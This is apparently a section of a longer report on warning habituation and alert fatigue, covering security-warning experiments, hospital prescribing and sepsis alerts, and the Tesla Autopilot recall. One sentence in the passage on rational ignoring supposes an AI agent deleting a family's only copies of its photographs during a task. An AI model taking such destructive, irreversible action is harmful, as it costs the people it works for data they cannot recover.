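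This reply shows that appearance matters, since the two groups differed in little else. The 21-point gap between them at the end is the part of the decline that changing the appearance prevented. The 11 points that the polymorphic group still lost could come from habituation to the changing designs, from learning that the threat was empty, or from boredom with the task, so the result does not show that habituation caused the whole decline.

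People may also click through warnings out of habit, which Vance and colleagues distinguish from habituation in an appendix. Habituation weakens attention to the warning, while a habit is a learned action that a cue triggers automatically, such as moving the mouse to "Allow" whenever a box appears. In the C-HIP model described earlier, habituation acts at the attention stage and habit at the behaviour stage. A polymorphic warning may therefore restore attention without breaking the habit if the button stays in the same place.

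People may also habituate to warnings they have not yet seen. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) studied how habituation to routine notifications can carry over to security warnings that look similar. One analysis cited by the BYU group found that Android users received nearly 26 notifications a day. If habituation does carry over, a product maker that counts only its own warnings will underestimate how much repetition its users have already had.

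Anderson told BYU's news service that the difficulty is varying a warning's design enough to keep people's attention but not so much that it annoys them.

### Forcing people to look at the text

Another way to counter repetition is to stop people from proceeding until they have dealt with the important part of the message. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested several such designs on workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first experiment, 2,277 people believed they were reviewing online games. One game displayed a box that looked like a Windows message and asked them to install software. For some participants the box named the publisher as Microsoft, and for others as "Miicr0s0ft", a clue that the software might be malicious.

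With a plain box, 63% of people installed the software from Microsoft and 61% installed it from the fake publisher, so the publisher's name made almost no difference. The "swipe" design required people to move the mouse across the name before they could install, and the "type" design made them retype it. A third design moved a yellow highlight from the install option to the name and disabled that option for five seconds. For comparison, the researchers tried a purely visual design that showed the name in yellow on black, following an American standard for warning signs.

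In another experiment, the researchers tested the same designs under heavy repetition. Participants had to dismiss as many boxes as they could in five minutes. Each box contained a line of text that at first only showed how many they had dismissed. After two and a half minutes, the line changed to an instruction to press "No", which would let them finish early. The researchers recorded how many people followed the instruction the first time it appeared.

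| Design | Installed from Microsoft | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Followed the new instruction at once, after repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain box | 63% | 61% | 14% |
| Yellow on black | 65% | 39% | 15% |
| Highlight and delay | 60% | 31% | 59% |
| Swipe | 56% | 36% | 58% |
| Type | 60% | 32% | 74% |

The yellow text worked well on people seeing it for the first time but hardly better than the plain box on people who had seen it many times. A test that shows each participant a warning once could therefore favour a design that soon stops working. With the plain box, 61% of participants never followed the instruction, even though it would have saved them time.

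People in the plain group had dismissed far more boxes than the others, because a plain box is quicker to clear. When the researchers showed another group only 22 plain boxes, about as many as people with the blocking designs saw, 13% followed the instruction at once. The difference in the number of boxes therefore does not explain the result. Annoyance may explain some of it, because people who disliked swiping or typing had more reason to try a different button.

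Everyone in this experiment had seen many boxes, so it could not show how much effectiveness each design lost through repetition. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) varied the number of boxes people saw before the text changed. With a plain box, the share who responded to the change fell to a third as repetition increased. Some of the designs that delayed people also lost effectiveness, but the two that made people interact with the text, by swiping or typing, did not.

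People took a median of 37 seconds to swipe at first, but under five seconds with practice. Typing remained slow however often people did it. Both designs still delay the user at every harmless box, so they suit rare and serious decisions better than routine ones.

Paying attention to the warning did not always make people cautious. With the plain box, 53 of 87 people installed the software from "Miicr0s0ft", and 44 of the 53 failed to identify the publisher afterwards. With the type design, which made people retype the publisher's name, 31 of 96 installed it, and only eight of the 31 failed to pick out the name. Retyping prevented most of the uninformed installations, but the other 23 people knew the name was odd and installed the software anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

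### When something is at stake

Ignoring a box in these experiments cost people little. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated the 2014 experiment with the plain and swipe designs and then ran a version with money at stake, in an online study of 1,236 people. Participants built up a small bonus by responding correctly to the boxes, but ignoring an important instruction reset the bonus to zero. (Everyone received the maximum afterwards, for ethical reasons.)

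Repetition and design affected responses in both versions, confirming the original's main findings. The prospect of losing money made people significantly less likely to miss the instruction, and a larger bonus per click had more effect than a small one. People also became more careful after their first loss, but the effect was small and may have been brief.

Money helped, which suggests that people have some control over how much attention they give a repeated message, and that they give less when a mistake has no consequences for them. But responding to the boxes was the participants' main task. Outside an experiment, a warning usually interrupts something else, so real stakes might have a smaller effect.

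### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

People become habituated to warnings without deciding to, but they can also notice a warning, understand it and decide that heeding it is not worth the trouble. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users who reject security advice are often making a sensible economic choice. Everyone who follows the advice spends time and effort on it, but only a few of them would otherwise have been victims of an attack. The total effort can therefore exceed the harm it prevents, and security experts overlook this if they treat users' time as having no value.

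The same reasoning applies to a single alert. Suppose a share *p* of alerts is real, checking an alert takes *c* minutes, and ignoring a real one does harm equivalent to losing *L* minutes. Checking is then worthwhile on average only when *pL* is greater than *c*. If checking takes two minutes, the AI agent's precision of 1.9% makes it worthwhile only when *L* is more than about 105. If half the alerts were real, the threshold would be four minutes. A polymorphic design changes none of these quantities, and could leave users worse off by making them check more alerts that they had good reason to skip.

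This argument assumes that users have a fair idea of *p* and *L*, but most cannot tell how many of the alerts they dismissed were real, and they tend to underweight rare losses, as noted earlier. It also relies on an average, which suits small, frequent losses better than a single disaster, such as an agent deleting a family's only copies of its photographs. Finally, ignoring a prompt may be rational for the person who decides but bad for the people who bear the loss. An employee who approves an agent's action without reading the prompt saves a few seconds, while the employer or its customers suffer if the action exposes their data.

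The two explanations call for different remedies. If users have stopped noticing a warning, its maker can vary the design, show it less often or make users interact with the text. If they have noticed it but judged it not worth their time, the maker has to reduce false alarms or make the safe choice easier. The experiments suggest that both happen, since changing the warning's appearance improved adherence in the app store and money improved it in the replication. A maker cannot tell which problem it has from a falling adherence rate alone.

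## Prescribing alerts in hospitals

Hospitals can better estimate how often doctors are right to dismiss an alert, because a reviewer can check the patient's record afterwards. Researchers who count dismissed browser warnings cannot tell how many users were right to dismiss them. Like many organizations, hospitals buy software they cannot rewrite, so adding an alert is often the only fix they can make themselves.

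### How a prescribing system raises an alert

In many hospitals, doctors order drugs on a computer. When a doctor enters an order, the software checks it against a drug database and the information it has about the patient, such as other prescriptions and known allergies. If it finds a conflict, such as two drugs that interact, it displays a pop-up alert. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert by confirming the order.

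Outside companies usually supply both the software and the database. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* notes that vendors develop almost all electronic health records. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* explains that database vendors rate how dangerous an interaction is in general because they have no information about the individual patient. An alert can therefore describe an interaction correctly and still be useless for a particular patient.

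*Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Heleen van der Sijs, 2009) describes alerts at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam for pairs of drugs that are safe together only if the patient takes them at different times. The alert had no button for adjusting the new order, so the doctor had to cancel the order and start again, or confirm it and correct it later. A doctor who then entered the right interval got the same alert again, because the software did not take times into account. Doctors also had to scroll down to see the advice about timing. Training reduced errors in giving these drugs from 56% to 36%, but the prescribed timing was still wrong in at least 79% of cases.

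Van der Sijs tested six Dutch prescribing systems that all used the same national drug database, with 29 situations that should trigger an alert and 19 that should not. The systems raised 38% to 79% of the necessary alerts and correctly showed no alert in 11% to 84% of the harmless situations. For the system at Erasmus, theLATTER figure was 21%. Systems that did better on one measure also did better on the other, so the vendors of the weaker systems could have reduced false alarms without missing more hazards.

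### When an override is a mistake

In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. A 2020 review by Poly, Islam and colleagues, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, covered 23 studies and found a similar range, from 46% to 96%.

Many of these overrides are good decisions. The patient may have taken both drugs for years without trouble, the record may list an allergy the patient does not have, or the doctor may already be monitoring the risk. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The 2006 review also found three studies that looked for harm after overrides, and adverse events followed 2% to 6% of the overrides in those studies. Two of the studies judged whether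 the events were preventable. Preventable events followed 0.8% of overrides in one and none in the other.

Other reviewers have been much stricter. In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, pharmacists and doctors compared overrides with patients' records and published guidelines, and judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate. The results varied greatly by type of alert. In a study by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 60% of interaction alerts. The reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate but only 12% of the interaction overrides. A hospital that looked only at override rates would have worried more about the allergy alerts.

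In another study from the same review, set in intensive care, reviewers judged 82% of overrides of drug interaction alerts appropriate. These judgments are hard to compare between studies because each team wrote its own criteria. Reviewers within a study usually agreed, but this shows only that they applied their criteria consistently.

Judging an override by the reason the doctor gives is also difficult. A common reason is "will monitor", and van der Sijs checked how often monitoring followed one kind of alert. Some drug combinations can disturb the heart's rhythm, and doctors who prescribe them should record an electrocardiogram (ECG). Of 168 patients whose doctors had overridden such an alert, only 33% had an ECG within a month. Forty-nine patients had one both before and after the override, and 31% of these showed a change that put them at risk of a dangerous arrhythmia. The proportion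 among all 168 may well have been lower, because doctors were more likely to test patients with other risk factors.

The greatest worry is that a doctor who correctly dismisses many alerts will also dismiss an important one. Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Half of CDS prescription alert overrides are inappropriate* describes a two-year-old boy whose record listed an allergy to sulfonamide antibiotics. Staff overrode more than 100 allergy alerts to give him other medicines. When the system began to raise an alert for a new allergy, he continued to receive an unsuitable drug. His condition worsened and he later died. The doctors who published the case attributed the error to desensitization after so many overrides.

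### Overload and habituation

Clinicians call this problem alert fatigue, a term that covers two explanations. One is overload, in which clinicians get too many uninformative alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitization, in which they get used to seeing the same alert. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the two in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*.

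Ancker and colleagues analysed records from 112 primary care doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. The records included about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, and 326,000 alerts about allergies and drug interactions. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. The reminders are more informative than the drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts and that rate had little room to fall further.

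The table compares clinicians above and below the median on each measure.

| Measure (median) | Reminders accepted, clinicians above median | Reminders accepted, clinicians below median |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per year (790) | 20.7% | 21.7% |
| Visits per year (1,357) | 21.8% | 20.6% |
| Reminders per visit (3.2) | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats (26%) | 17.0% | 25.4% |

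Clinicians who got more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, as did clinicians who more often got the same reminder again for the same patient within a year. The number of patients they saw made almost no difference. After adjustment for other factors, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% relative reduction in the acceptance rate, and each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats with a 10% relative reduction. If these associations are causal, a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and just under 10% with two more. Reducing repeats from 26% to 16% of reminders would raise acceptance from 20% to about 25%. The associations may not be causal, because the study compared different clinicians, and those with sicker patients probably get more reminders.

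Repeated reminders seem to fail because the clinician has already decided. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats for the same patient when they had overridden the first reminder, and 52% when they had accepted it. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (Isaac, Weissman and Davis, 2009) found a similar pattern with drug alerts. The odds that a clinician would accept an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had taken the drug before.

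Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitization by following six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients. It probably fell because many patients seen late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly before declining, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

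This is weak evidence against habituation. The six reminders were new, but they appeared in a format clinicians had already seen thousands of times, so much of the habituation could have happened before the study began. The researchers mention an earlier trial by Embi and Leonard, in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The stronger finding is that a hospital can expect clinicians to accept fewer reminders when it adds more. A new reminder's own acceptance rate therefore doesn't show its full effect, because the reminder may also make clinicians less likely to accept the others.

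Timing can also make a useful alert seem irrelevant. The New York reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), hospital staff said they quickly dismissed alerts shown at that moment, because they had opened the record to do something else.

### Ranking alerts by severity

If too many minor alerts hide the serious ones, a hospital can display the two kinds differently. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One showed all interaction alerts the same way, while the other varied the display by severity and blocked the most dangerous combinations with a hard stop. The researchers analysed 71,350 alerts from February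 2004 to February 2005.

| Alerts | Compliance without ranking | Compliance with ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All interactions | 10% | 29% |
| Moderately severe | 10% | 29% |
| Most severe | 34% | 100% |

The 100% figure reflects the hard stop, which left doctors no way to proceed, so it is not evidence that they paid more attention. The difference for moderately severe alerts is more informative because it does not depend on the hard stop. But the researchers did not assign hospitals or doctors at random, and the two centres may have differed in other ways.

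Telling doctors how serious an alert is may not be enough. Van der Sijs added a severity rating to the top of each interaction alert at Erasmus and left the rest of the process unchanged. Overrides rose from 10.8 to 12.8 per 100 orders. They rose at every severity level, by 25% for medium alerts and 6% for the most serious ones. Yet 62% of the 42 doctors who answered a survey said the rating was useful. The hospital's log recorded only overridden alerts, so some of the increase could have come from doctors ordering more interacting drugs. Doctors may also have monitored patients more closely after overriding. Even if both happened, the result would not show that the rating made prescribing safer.

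Ranking also requires agreement on what is severe. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* calls for ratings that reflect the balance of risk and benefit, which depends on the patient's illness and on whether a good alternative exists. It reports no consensus on how many levels of severity there should be or what to call them.

### A near-hard stop that doctors could override

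The University of Pennsylvania's hospitals tested an alert that was difficult to dismiss. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can cause serious bleeding in patients who also take the antibiotic combination trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Pharmacists already telephoned doctors who ordered both, but some doctors still prescribed them together. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the randomized trial that Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues published in 2010.

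The researchers assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians either to the existing telephone calls or to a new alert that blocked the order. Clinicians could get past the block by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the pneumonia exemption only seven times. The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

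Clinicians took the intended action after 57% of the 194 blocking alerts, which interrupted the order and required a telephone call. In the comparison group, where the system recorded when an alert would have appeared but didn't show it, they did so in 13.5% of 148 cases. The success rate was highest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the difference between the groups persisted until the end of the study.

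The ethics board at first questioned whether it was right to deny the comparison group such an obviously useful alert. It later stopped the trial early because four patients in the alert group did not get treatment they needed on time. One patient waited a day for warfarin, another waited three days for it, and a third waited three days for the antibiotic. The fourth, who was critically ill, did not get the antibiotic as a preventive treatment. The researchers found no infection or blood clot caused by these delays.

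Four patients is a large number when only 52 in that group were involved in an alert. But the trial did not count how many bleeds the alert prevented, so it could not establish whether the benefits outweighed the harms, as Strom and Schinnar acknowledge. It did show that changing what doctors order does not necessarily improve care. The 100% compliance rate for hard stops in Paterno's study has the same limitation, because it does not show whether any patient went without a drug they needed.

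A hard stop is easier to justify when nearly every blocked order is dangerous and a safe alternative is readily available. If some patients need the blocked drug, the hospital also needs a fast way to make exceptions and someone to check that treatment has not lapsed. In the Pennsylvania trial, researchers found the four delays by reviewing possible harms every month.

### Switching alerts off

A hospital can also remove alerts that doctors nearly always override, but it is hard to decide which ones. Van der Sijs showed 24 frequently overridden interaction alerts to 18 doctors and six hospital pharmacists and asked which alerts the hospital could safely switch off. Most wanted to remove some, but the most widely supported removal got only 13 of 24 votes. A quarter of the respondents wanted to keep all the alerts, some because they feared that less experienced colleagues relied on them.

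Removing alerts by a simple rule can discard the useful ones too. After complaints about too many alerts for drugs that affect heart rhythm, the managers of the Dutch drug database narrowed the criteria. Van der Sijs applied the new criteria to the 49 patients who had ECGs before and after an override. They would have removed 53% of the alerts but identified only 47% of the patients at risk. Precision did not change, so deleting about half the alerts at random would have done roughly as well. The database still ignored risk factors such as age, low potassium and heart disease, so it could not distinguish the patients at risk from the others. Erasmus did not adopt the new criteria.

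Removing irrelevant alerts can raise the acceptance rate even if doctors pay no more attention to the alerts that remain. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant drug interaction alerts. Acceptance therefore doubled, from 7% to 14%. Removing half the alerts would produce that increase without any change in behaviour, if pharmacists had always overridden the ones removed. The same caution applies to Chrome's practice of storing dismissals of warnings for longer. The hospital can still claim fewer interruptions as a benefit without relying on the acceptance rate.

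Some alerts work better when they go to someone other than the prescriber. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts* reviewed alerts shown to pharmacists as they processed prescriptions. In one randomized trial, these alerts used patients' laboratory results to identify drugs that the patients should avoid or take at a different dose. Prescriptions were inappropriate in 33% of cases with the alerts and 49% without them. The alerts were specific to each patient and reached pharmacists when their task was to check the prescription.

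Most research on prescribing alerts is less rigorous than that trial. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 13 were randomized trials and 56 compared prescribing before and after a change. Only 12 of those 56 accounted for seasonal effects. A hospital that introduces an alert in winter and measures its effect in spring will also be treating different illnesses.

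### The Epic sepsis model

The alerts described so far mostly follow fixed rules about drugs. Hospitals also use alerts from statistical and machine-learning models that estimate how likely a patient is to become seriously ill. One of the most widely used models predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic Systems, a large vendor of hospital records software, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

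Researchers at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, 7% of the stays involved sepsis, and the model missed 67% of those cases while raising alerts on 18% of all stays. Its precision was 12%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Staff would have to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they looked only at each patient's first alert.

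Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 76% to 83%, while the Michigan researchers found 63%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 50%. Part of the disagreement was over when sepsis begins. Epic had identified cases from billing records and dated their onset to when doctors intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded alerts that came after treatment had started.

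An alert has little value if the doctor already suspects sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that Michigan researchers later examined the model's scores for 77,000 patients. They found that it appeared accurate mainly when they included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. One reason is that the model's first version used antibiotic orders as a clue, so it could raise an alert because a doctor had already ordered them.

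Alert numbers could also change suddenly. Across 24 hospitals, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% around the arrival of COVID-19, as Jercich reported in *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained of too many.

Epic rebuilt its sepsis model instead of only rewording the alert. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company released the new version in August 2022 and adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can retrain the new version on their own patients' records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

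Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version did better at every site. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, its precision was between 13% and 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. In the cases the new version caught, the typical alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the site.

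Even so, most alerts were false. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts. At five minutes per check, that would take roughly two to three hours per case. That could be a good use of time for such a dangerous illness, provided staff learn something new from the alert and can keep checking carefully after 20 false alarms. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives.

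Precision also depends on what researchers count. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) examined 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, where the new model was running in the background without showing its alerts to staff. Counting each stay once, they found an AUC of 86% and a precision of 14.5%, or six false alerts for every true one. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When the researchers assessed its predictions hour by hour, the AUC fell to 62% and precision to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse would experience if every high score triggered an alert.

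Hospitals often limit the burden of alerts by muting further ones for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found in a simulation that an eight-hour pause greatly reduced the number of alerts, and they recommend such pauses, although precision stayed low. But Tuttle and colleagues found that with an eight-hour pause, the AUC fell to 53%, barely better than guessing. Patients who eventually developed sepsis often triggered an early false alarm, and the pause suppressed the alert that would have come shortly before they became ill. The hospitals in Tuttle's study used a version of the model that had not been retrained on local records, so the loss might be smaller elsewhere. A hospital still needs to test the model with the pause in place, because results without the pause do not apply.

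### Using AI to filter alerts

Machine learning might also help decide which prescribing alerts a doctor sees. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes systems that learn how individual prescribers respond and suppress alerts accordingly. Studies have shown this is feasible, but only at single hospitals.

Clinicians' past responses are a risky guide to which alerts matter. In the study by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode 60% of interaction alerts, and reviewers judged most of those overrides inappropriate. A filter trained only on such responses would tend to hide the alerts that these clinicians were wrong to dismiss. It would also raise the acceptance rate, the hospital's usual measure, while prescribing stayed the same or got worse. To avoid this, developers would have to train and test the filter on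 reviewers' judgments or patient outcomes, which take much longer to collect than override logs.

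## The Tesla Autopilot recall

Reminders in a partly automated car prompt the driver to keep supervising for as long as the system is on, even though the car does most of the driving, whereas a prescribing alert prompts a doctor to reconsider a single order. The car checks whether the driver has complied using whatever its sensors can measure. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because the reminders and other controls in its Autopilot system might not prevent misuse. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed its investigation in April 2024 because of the recall, and on the same day opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked.

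### How Autopilot checks on the driver

Autopilot combines two features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows down for the vehicle in front, while Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Tesla classes the combination as Level 2 on the driving automation scale from SAE International, an engineering body. At Level 2 the car can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must supervise it and be ready to take over at any moment. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the driver remains the operator of the vehicle and must keep "their hands on the steering wheel at all times".

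The driver has to supervise because Autopilot cannot detect or respond to everything in the car's path. If Autopilot misses an obstacle while the driver is not watching, the car often hits it at high speed.

No car on the market can measure a driver's attention directly, so every system relies on an indirect measure. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes the measure used in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. A sensor detected turning force on the steering wheel, which was treated as a sign that the driver's hands were on the wheel. Some cars also had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it to check attention.

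When the sensor detected too little force, the car began a sequence of reminders. It first showed a grey icon of two hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and a written request to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did not respond, the icon turned red, the light flashed faster, and the car sounded one short tone and then two. Finally the tone became continuous, the car slowed down, and the driver lost Autosteer for the rest of the trip. This lockout was the only stage that was a hard stop rather than a reminder. The system sometimes skipped stages.

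### What the crash review found

NHTSA began investigating in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. Its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 crashes reported by the end of August 2023. Investigators set aside 489 of them because there was too little data, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated.

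The other 467 crashes fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These frontal crashes killed 14 people. In 145, the car lost grip, for example on a wet road. In the remaining 111, the driver had apparently cancelled Autosteer by accident while the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering.

Investigators had enough data on 109 frontal crashes to work out how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results.

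| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. A car travelling at 65 miles an hour covers about 145 metres in that time. NHTSA also examined how drivers responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of them the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all.

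Autopilot's reminders failed even though the drivers in these crashes had not ignored them. The drivers had met the system's attention criteria, but a driver could meet those criteria and still not see a truck across the road.

The visibility figures show that many of the crashes NHTSA reviewed were avoidable, which the agency needed to establish to call the controls inadequate. The review cannot show how often Autopilot drivers are inattentive, because it leaves out everyone who looked up and braked in time, and it does not give a crash rate. For many of the later crashes, NHTSA relied mainly on Tesla's own descriptions, although the results resembled those of the more detailed earlier analysis.

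NHTSA blamed Autopilot's checks on the driver, which it considered too weak for how much the system let the driver leave to the car. It called Tesla an outlier among makers of Level 2 systems. Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering, and Autosteer switched off if they overcame the resistance. Other makers' systems paused while the driver steered and then resumed. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas other makers use words such as "assist". Tesla was thus using reminders to encourage involvement that other parts of its design discouraged.

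### What the recall changed

Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023 to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It covered 2,031,220 cars, and owners received the remedy as a free software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists five changes.

| Problem | Change | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers do not notice that Autosteer is off | An optional setting starts Autopilot with a single pull. With this setting, an accidental steering override also cancels cruise control, so the car slows down more noticeably | Change to the car's behaviour, but optional |
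| Drivers use Autopilot off highways | Stricter attention requirements near traffic controls | Stricter reminders |
| Drivers stop paying attention just after starting Autopilot | Closer monitoring in the first moments | Stricter reminders |
| Drivers repeatedly stop supervising | One-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether a cabin camera is available | Restriction |
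| Alerts are small and badly placed | Larger text, closer to the driver's line of sight, on Model 3 and Model Y only | More visible reminders |

Three of the five changes only adjust reminders. The suspension is a restriction because a driver cannot dismiss it, but it comes late. According to NHTSA, each forced disengagement follows three "strikes" for inattention, so a driver could get nine or fifteen strikes before losing Autopilot for a week. The suspension also depends on the same monitoring that had classified inattentive drivers as attentive.

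The single-pull setting comes closest to a redesign. It removes the confusing state in which the car holds its speed but no longer steers, and the slowdown gives the driver a physical cue. However, Tesla left it off by default on cars already on the road.

Tesla could have restricted where Autopilot works. Its recall report describes Autosteer as intended for controlled-access highways, unless the driver is using a separate feature for city streets. Yet the update let drivers keep using Autosteer on other roads, with stricter checks near traffic controls. The car has to recognise those places to apply the checks, so Tesla could probably have used the same information to block Autosteer there. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, a page for owners, emphasises that the recall does not disable Autosteer.

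Some limits came from the hardware, since older cars have no cabin camera. Tesla sent those cars the update later. But the opt-in setting and letting drivers use Autosteer on ordinary roads were software choices.

### What US law requires of a remedy

US law requires a carmaker to fix a safety defect free of charge, and lets it choose whether to repair the vehicle, replace it, or refund the price minus depreciation. If it chooses repair but does not complete an adequate one within a reasonable time, it must offer a replacement or refund. The statute does not rank design changes above warnings or specify how much an adequate repair must reduce the risk. A software update that adds warnings can therefore qualify as an adequate repair.

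Tesla's report defined the defect as controls whose "prominence and scope" might not be sufficient to prevent misuse. Larger text makes an alert more prominent, but a harder test under the same definition is whether the controls now prevent misuse. A regulator applying that test should ask for evidence about what drivers do.

If NHTSA decides after a hearing that a manufacturer has not met the remedy requirements, it can order further action. *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes* (Krisher, 2024) reports that safety experts thought NHTSA could seek further remedies, make Tesla limit where Autopilot works, or force the company to disable it until it was fixed. NHTSA can also demand information, and in 2024 a manufacturer that failed to answer properly risked a penalty of up to $27,168 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $136 million for a related series of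 violations.

### Ninety-nine percent updated

Manufacturers must report every quarter how many recalled vehicles they have fixed. Tesla did very well by this measure. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counts 2,007,492 cars as remedied by the end of 2025, or 98.8% of the total. About 90% had been remedied by the end of March 2024. Software updates make such a high completion rate possible because owners do not have to visit a workshop.

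The remedy consists largely of reminders, so its effect depends largely on how drivers respond. The completion rate measures only the share of cars that received the new software, not whether drivers watch the road more or have even switched on the optional setting.

NHTSA opened the follow-up inquiry on 25 April 2024 (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Investigators had found 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. All three earlier types of crash had recurred, with nine frontal crashes, six involving a loss of grip, and five following an accidental steering override.

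These 20 crashes in about four and a half months do not prove that the remedy failed, since no realistic remedy would prevent every crash. The monthly number is lower than before the recall, when NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types in roughly a year, but the two counts are not comparable. The 20 came from a preliminary analysis and included only updated cars, while Tesla was still sending the update to others. Crash reports can also arrive late. CBT News' *NHTSA probes Tesla over delayed crash reports tied to driver-assistance systems* describes a separate investigation into repeated delays by Tesla. NHTSA would need crashes per mile with and without the remedy to tell whether it helped.

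With the cabin camera obscured, the agency's testers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. This result does not show whether the warnings improved when the camera had a clear view.

NHTSA also objected that owners of existing cars had to find the single-pull setting in a menu and could easily reverse it. Its testers could change the setting while driving. NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not made the setting the default and how many cars had it switched on each week.

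Tesla had meanwhile changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that follows activation. NHTSA did not specify in its letter whether the change made the monitoring stricter or looser. The change illustrates how a regulator can accept one version of a software remedy and later find that cars are running another. Approval should therefore cover future changes, or at least require the maker to report them.

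Tesla had also released updates outside the recall to reduce crashes from hydroplaning and collisions in turn lanes at high speed. NHTSA had raised both problems before the recall and wanted to know why the remedy did not include these fixes. The updates suggest that Tesla could do more than remind drivers, at least for some types of crash.

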